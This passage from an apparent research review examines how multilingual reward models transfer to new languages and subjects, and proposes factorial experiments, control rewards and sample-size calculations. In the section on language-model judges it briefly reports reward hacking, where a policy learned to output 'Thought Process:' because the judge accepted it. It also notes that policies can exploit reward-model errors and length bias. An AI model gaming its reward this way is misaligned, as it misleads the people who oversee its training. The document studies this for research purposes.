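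$$e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

With a margin of 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the starting model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model could judge answers perfectly and still write a correct one only about once in 45,000 attempts.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard. Implicit reward models picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for explicit ones, yet never produced a valid route themselves. So a model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them, even when the same network does both.

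This weakens Swamy and colleagues' explanation for the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of reward model. It doesn't rule out their broader claim that a simple reward narrows the search for a good policy. That claim also depends on generalisation, because a reward model can guide the search only if it ranks new answers correctly. A simple reward may transfer more easily to another language, but the simplest rule that fits the labels could be a preference for longer answers.

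### When the judge shares the reward model's biases

A rise in win rate may mean only that the reward model and the judge score the same traits highly. If both score confident answers higher, best-of-*n* will select confident answers and the win rate will rise, even if those answers are no more accurate.

A weak shared preference can have a large effect on win rates. Suppose a reward model's scores are unrelated to quality, but both its scores and the judge's have a correlation of 0.5 with the same irrelevant feature. If they have nothing else in common, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.25. With the normal distributions assumed earlier, best-of-64 would then have a win rate of about 66% without improving quality. This is well above Wu and colleagues' average for summaries.

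Using more than one language model as a judge gives only limited protection against judging errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. They also describe a policy, trained with a language model as its source of reward, that learned to answer "Thought Process:" 94% of the time because the judge accepted this as correct. A second judge with the same weakness would also have marked these answers correct. In Wu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the reward models and one of the two judges came from the same model family, PaLM-2.

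Human evaluation is a better check, because people should have seen little or no improvement if shared machine biases had produced Wu and colleagues' results. People preferred the aligned policy's summaries in every combination they judged, so machine bias is unlikely to explain the summarisation results in English and Spanish. They did not judge summaries in the other four languages, and the Spanish dialogue result with an English reward model was inconclusive.

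Human evaluators can also share a reward model's biases, since it learned from human labels. If labellers are impressed by a confident tone, the reward model may reward it and the evaluators may approve. This is a problem if the aim is to make answers more accurate or useful, but not if success means only that people prefer them.

Swamy and colleagues checked their results without GPT-4o by calculating how well each policy fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The two-stage method still did better. This rules out bias in GPT-4o's judgments as the cause of its advantage, but any bias in the human comparisons would affect this measure too.

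Tests with fixed answers avoid both kinds of shared bias, since no judge's preferences affect whether an answer is correct. Song and colleagues' reward model raised a Qwen2.5 policy's accuracy on one such test, MMLU-Pro. But Shao and colleagues found that even rewarding wrong answers improved Qwen2.5 models' performance in mathematics. A fixed-answer test can therefore confirm that a policy improved, but for a Qwen policy, showing that the reward model caused the improvement requires a comparison with spurious rewards.

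## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Nearly all the explanations so far predict that a transferred reward model can raise the win rate above 50%. They make different predictions for experiments that change only the labels, only the policy's prompts or only the reward. Wu and colleagues changed the subject, label format and base model together. A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of these factors, can separate their effects.

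### A factorial design

The experiment would combine three languages (English, Spanish and Swahili), three subjects (news summaries, everyday advice and school mathematics) and two label formats (good-or-bad and pairwise), giving 18 kinds of training set. Each kind would be used to train three reward models on separate samples of labels, so that the effect of one lucky sample isn't mistaken for a property of the language. The experiment would do this with both a Qwen and a Llama model, because spurious rewards improve Qwen policies far more often than Llama policies, for a total of 108 reward models.

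Each model family also has one SFT policy that can answer in all three languages and subjects. Each reward model is then used to train nine copies of its family's policy, one for each combination of target language and subject, for a total of 972 reinforcement-learning runs. In *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), each PPO run with a 4-billion-parameter policy took about three hours on eight GPUs. At that rate, 972 runs would take about 23,000 GPU-hours. Best-of-64 needs much less compute because the SFT policy generates 64 answers to each prompt only once, and all the reward models in its family score those same answers.

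Translators can put the same prompts into each language, and native speakers can judge the same answers in both formats, but the labels are harder to match. Labeling two answers good or bad can give up to two bits of information, while comparing them gives at most one. The main experiment should therefore use the same answers for both formats, and a smaller one should use the same number of labels.

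Label quality also differs between subjects, since people agree about mathematics far more than about advice. If two annotators each pick the better answer with probability *p*, independently of each other, they agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

Mathematics may be a good source for transfer partly because its labels are cleaner. One test would be to train reward models on the original mathematics labels and on a copy with 23% of the labels flipped at random. The flipped labels would be about as unreliable as chat labels, on which annotators typically agree 65% of the time. If annotators err independently, that rate implies that each label is correct about 77% of the time.

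### Control rewards

To measure how much a reward model contributed, we need to compare its results with those of a worthless or very crude reward. We can run four controls through the same best-of-64 and reinforcement-learning steps.

The simplest control is a random reward, which scores each answer by coin toss. In best-of-64 its win rate should be 50%, so any other result points to a fault in the judging. In reinforcement learning it measures how much the policy improves without any information about quality. Every policy needs its own run of this control, because Mao and colleagues found that the same answers and coin tosses helped one checkpoint of a model more than another.

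A reward model trained on shuffled labels is a stricter control. Pairwise labels can be shuffled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. The resulting model learns nothing about people's preferences, but unlike a coin toss it always gives the same answer the same score, so a policy can learn to exploit it. Good-or-bad labels should be shuffled among answers to the same prompt, which preserves any information about which prompts are easy but removes the information needed to rank answers. A single shuffled model might favour good answers by accident, so the experiment needs several.

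The length-only control gives longer answers higher scores if the labellers preferred longer answers, and lower scores if they preferred shorter ones. Its score needs to stop rising near the length of the longest labelled answers. Otherwise reinforcement learning would push answers to the maximum length, and the control would do worse than a reward model that gives higher scores to somewhat longer answers.

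The last control is a bag-of-words reward, a linear model fitted to the same labels using only the words an answer contains as input. In a new language, little would carry over except names, numbers and punctuation. If it works well in its own language and fails in others, vocabulary can't explain a neural reward model's transfer.

All rewards should have the same average spread over the SFT policy's answers to a prompt, so that no control does badly only because its scores are close together.

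### What to measure

Experiments should measure pairwise accuracy on the policy's own answers before and after training. They should separately test how well the reward model picks the best of several answers. Su and colleagues compared two ways of training a reward model on mathematics, code and safety, then tested both on creative writing. Their method was 5.3 points better at picking the best answer from a group but 2.8 points worse at judging pairs.

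Researchers can calculate reward variance from the same answers. They could also translate good and bad answers to one prompt into all three languages and score every version, to distinguish score offsets between languages from weak fault detection. Some training runs should let the policy choose its language, to see whether it moves towards the one with the highest scores.

To measure the win rate, people should compare the two answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them. To see how far improvements spread within a policy, researchers could test each trained policy on the eight combinations of language and subject missing from its training prompts. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) has already done this for languages by training nine base models in each of eleven languages. Transfer was strong among languages with plenty of text and weaker for Swahili and Telugu. English was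 often not the best language to train in.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "gain" means a win rate above 50%. Several explanations could be partly right, so the size of each gain matters as well as whether there is one.

| Explanation | New language, same subject | New subject, same language | Controls and other checks | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
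| The reward model learned a general notion of quality | Gain | Gain | Trained reward beats every control | No gain on new subjects |
| It learned a notion of quality specific to its subject | Gain | Little or no gain | Trained reward beats every control within its subject | Equal gain on new subjects |
| It learned to favour length or other surface features | Gain | Gain only where judges like the same features | Length-only or bag-of-words reward does about as well | Trained reward still wins among answers matched for length and format |
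| The policy already had the ability | Gain from reinforcement learning but not best-of-64 | Same | Random and shuffled-label rewards do about as well | Random and shuffled-label rewards leave the win rate at 50% |
| A wide spread of scores speeds up training | Faster gain with higher variance | Same | Squeezing the scores together slows reinforcement learning but not best-of-64 | Squeezing the scores makes no difference |
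| Improvements spread within the policy | Gain without training prompts in that language | Gain without training prompts in that subject | No such gain from best-of-64 | Gain only on the kind of prompts used in training |
| The judge shares the reward model's biases | Gain with a language model as judge, less with people | Same | Little gain on questions with fixed answers | People prefer the answers just as strongly |
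| A foreign reward model avoids overfitting to the policy's language | Foreign reward model beats the native one | No prediction | The advantage grows with longer training | Native reward model does at least as well when labels match |

The first two explanations make different predictions only when the subject changes.

### Dividing up the variation

With every combination filled in, the win rate can be written as a sum of separate effects. Let *ℓ*, *s* and *f* be the language, subject and format of the labels, and *ℓ*′ and *s*′ the language and subject of the policy's prompts. Then

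$$w=\mu+a_\ell+b_s+c_f+d_{\ell'}+e_{s'}+(ad)_{\ell\ell'}+(be)_{ss'}+\dots+\varepsilon.$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, and each single letter is how far the average for one language, subject or format departs from it. The terms in brackets are interactions, the effects of particular pairings. If reward models transfer well between languages but not between subjects, (*ad*) will be small, while (*be*) will be large and positive wherever the subjects match. The dots stand for the remaining interactions, including those with format, and ε is the error. A factor's share of the variation is the sum of its squared effects over all the cells, divided by the total squared deviation from *μ*.

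These shares depend heavily on which conditions an experiment includes. In Wu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning results for summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, the target language accounts for 73% of the variation and the source language for 17%. Most of the target's share comes from the Russian policies, which changed little during training and all stayed near 50%. Without them, the source language accounts for 62% and the target for only 12%. The choice of reward model therefore mattered a great deal when the policy changed, which was not apparent from the best-of-64 results. The remaining 26% may be mostly sampling error, since GPT-4 judged at most 1,000 prompts from each dataset.

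Shares of variation also don't show how much of the improvement came from the reward model. Estimating that requires subtracting the gains from the controls. Suppose a transferred reward model has a win rate of 60%, the length-only reward 56% and the shuffled-label reward 51%. Of the ten-point gain over 50%, one point required no information about preferences and another five required only length. At most four points came from anything subtler. This division is rough because a good reward model may also use length sensibly.

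### Why a correlation isn't enough

Accuracy and win rate can rise together without one causing the other. In Wu and colleagues' best-of-64 summaries, the correlation between the two across all 36 combinations is 0.46. Subtracting each target language's average from both measures lowers it to 0.21. Much of the original correlation arises because summaries in some languages were both easier to classify and easier to improve.

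Comparing different reward models on one policy removes that problem but leaves others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained the same Tulu policy with 17 reward models and tested the results on cultural questions in many languages. The reward models' accuracy on *M-RewardBench* explained less than 10% of the variation in outcomes, while their accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, which covers ten cultures, explained over 60%.

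This is good evidence that a test should resemble the intended use. But the 17 reward models also differed in base model and training data, either of which could affect both accuracy and the policy. GPT-4o helped build the benchmark and rated many of the policies' answers, so both measures may reflect its preferences. Some ranking errors do no harm, so *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that account for how much each error would harm training. These usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

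Changing accuracy deliberately would give a clearer answer. During training, take the scores for a group of answers to the same prompt and, with probability *q*, shuffle them among the answers. The spread of scores stays the same, while pairwise accuracy falls from *a* to

$$(1-q)\,a+\tfrac{q}{2}.$$

Shuffling the scores within 40% of the groups would lower the accuracy of a reward model that is right 75% of the time to 65%. If the policy then improves less, accuracy was responsible for part of the gain. A real reward model's errors are more consistent than these random ones, and a policy can learn to exploit them. A second version of the experiment should therefore mix in scores from a reward model trained on shuffled labels, then rescale the result to the original spread. Razin and colleagues did the opposite, squeezing the scores together without changing their order.

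### Sample sizes

Near a win rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error with *n* comparisons is

$$1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}.$$

This gives about 6 points either way for 250 comparisons and 10 points for 100, the numbers that Wu and colleagues' human judges made for each language pair. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two win rates, each needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25}{d^2}$$

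comparisons. The table gives the number needed for each win rate involved.

| Difference to detect | One win rate against 50% | Two win rates | Difference between two differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 | 390 | 780 |
| 5 points | 780 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 3 points | 2,180 | 4,400 | 8,700 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 9,800 | 19,600 |

The last column applies to interactions, such as whether changing the subject does more harm with pairwise labels than with good-or-bad labels. Each interaction involves four win rates, so detecting a three-point interaction takes nearly 35,000 comparisons in total.

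Changing the reward model can realistically shift a policy's score by a few points. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, replacing a 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times larger raised the policy's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam by about three points, while the choice of reward model changed coding scores by less than one point. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so three points is about one question.

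Comparing the two aligned policies directly requires fewer judgements. If the policies beat the SFT model 60% and 57% of the time, and quality varies as in the earlier normal model, the better one should win about 53% of direct comparisons. Detecting that advantage takes about 2,100 judgements, versus 8,800 when each policy is compared with the SFT model.

More judgements can't compensate for too few training runs. If the true win rate varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of two points, detecting a three-point difference would take seven runs in each group, even with unlimited judgements. Real variation may be larger, as it was in Mao and colleagues' coin-toss experiments.

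The factorial design helps because each run contributes to many comparisons. Of its 972 runs, 216 change only the language and 216 change only the subject. With 50 human judgements per run, or 48,600 in all, the experiment could detect a difference of about two points between those two groups. A single combination of labels, target and model family would have only 150 judgements, too few to conclude much about it.

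The design could also test whether reward models that transfer well across languages also transfer well across subjects. It could detect a correlation of 0.3 with 108 reward models, provided that language-model judges, checked against people, measured each model's transfer precisely. With six reward models, as in Wu and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the correlation would have to be about 0.92 to be detected. But three languages and three subjects are too few to generalise to other languages and subjects.

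### What recent studies have already tested

Yin and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the reinforcement-learning part of this design. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, general web questions (mostly scientific) or chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which checks the final answer, or from a public Skywork reward model. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and win rates on two sets of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval (length-adjusted) and Arena-Hard, all as percentages.

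| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did. MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so differences of one or two points mean little. The results support Yin and colleagues' conclusion that a reward model and open-ended prompts can improve a policy across subjects.

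However, the results don't show that the reward model's judgement transferred. Skywork had already learned from a large preference dataset, and Yin and colleagues didn't vary the subjects it covered. None of their eight main configurations used a random reward, but the verifier runs provide a partial control. Rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems produced 45% of the AlpacaEval gain and 71% of the Arena-Hard gain that chat training with the reward model produced. Much of the improvement in chat therefore didn't require a reward model that could judge chat.

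*MASPRM* (2025) varied a reward model's training data. Its reward models score intermediate steps to guide a search for answers by a group of language-model agents. A reward model trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised accuracy on the harder MATH dataset from 42.5% to 47.9%, while one trained on MATH itself raised it to 51.8%. The GSM8K model therefore achieved 58% of the MATH model's gain. This figure was between 54% and 59% for all four transfers tested, whereas Wu and colleagues' reward models kept essentially all of their best-of-64 gain in a new language. But each transfer was between similar datasets, both of mathematics or both of multiple-choice questions, and the search did not update the agents' weights.

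Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment adds some evidence from reinforcement learning. Their two Tulu reward models trained only on prompts unlike the policy's produced roughly 60% of the gain from those trained on similar prompts, using the midpoint of each range of gains. The prompts differed in source, not in a clearly defined subject.

The table lists comparisons that still seem to be missing. "None known" is not proof that nobody has tried.

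| Comparison | Nearest existing work | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in a low-resource language, then policy training in other languages | Wu and colleagues and Hong and colleagues, with higher-resource languages | Source languages such as Swahili |
| Labels in one subject, then reinforcement learning in another | *MASPRM* with search; Malik and colleagues with new prompts | Chat labels for a mathematics policy, and the reverse |
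| New language and new subject together, then policy training | None known | All combinations |
| Good-or-bad and pairwise labels for the same answers, then policy training | None known | Both formats in every subject |
| Random, shuffled-label, length-only and bag-of-words rewards in multilingual RLHF | Random rewards in mathematics; length-only rewards in chat and similar tasks | All four controls on the same multilingual policies |
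| Offsets between languages when the policy can choose its language | Zhou and colleagues, without policy training | Scores for answers in several languages to one prompt, then training |
| Blind human preference in every target language | Wu and colleagues, in English and Spanish | Other languages, and all changes of subject |

The easiest of these experiments to start needs no policy training. Razin and colleagues trained chat and mathematics reward models from the same starting models but measured only their accuracy. An SFT policy could generate 64 answers to each of several thousand chat and mathematics prompts, and both kinds of reward model, along with the four controls, could select among them. Repeating the test in Spanish would show whether the reward models that keep their gains in a new language also keep them in a new subject.
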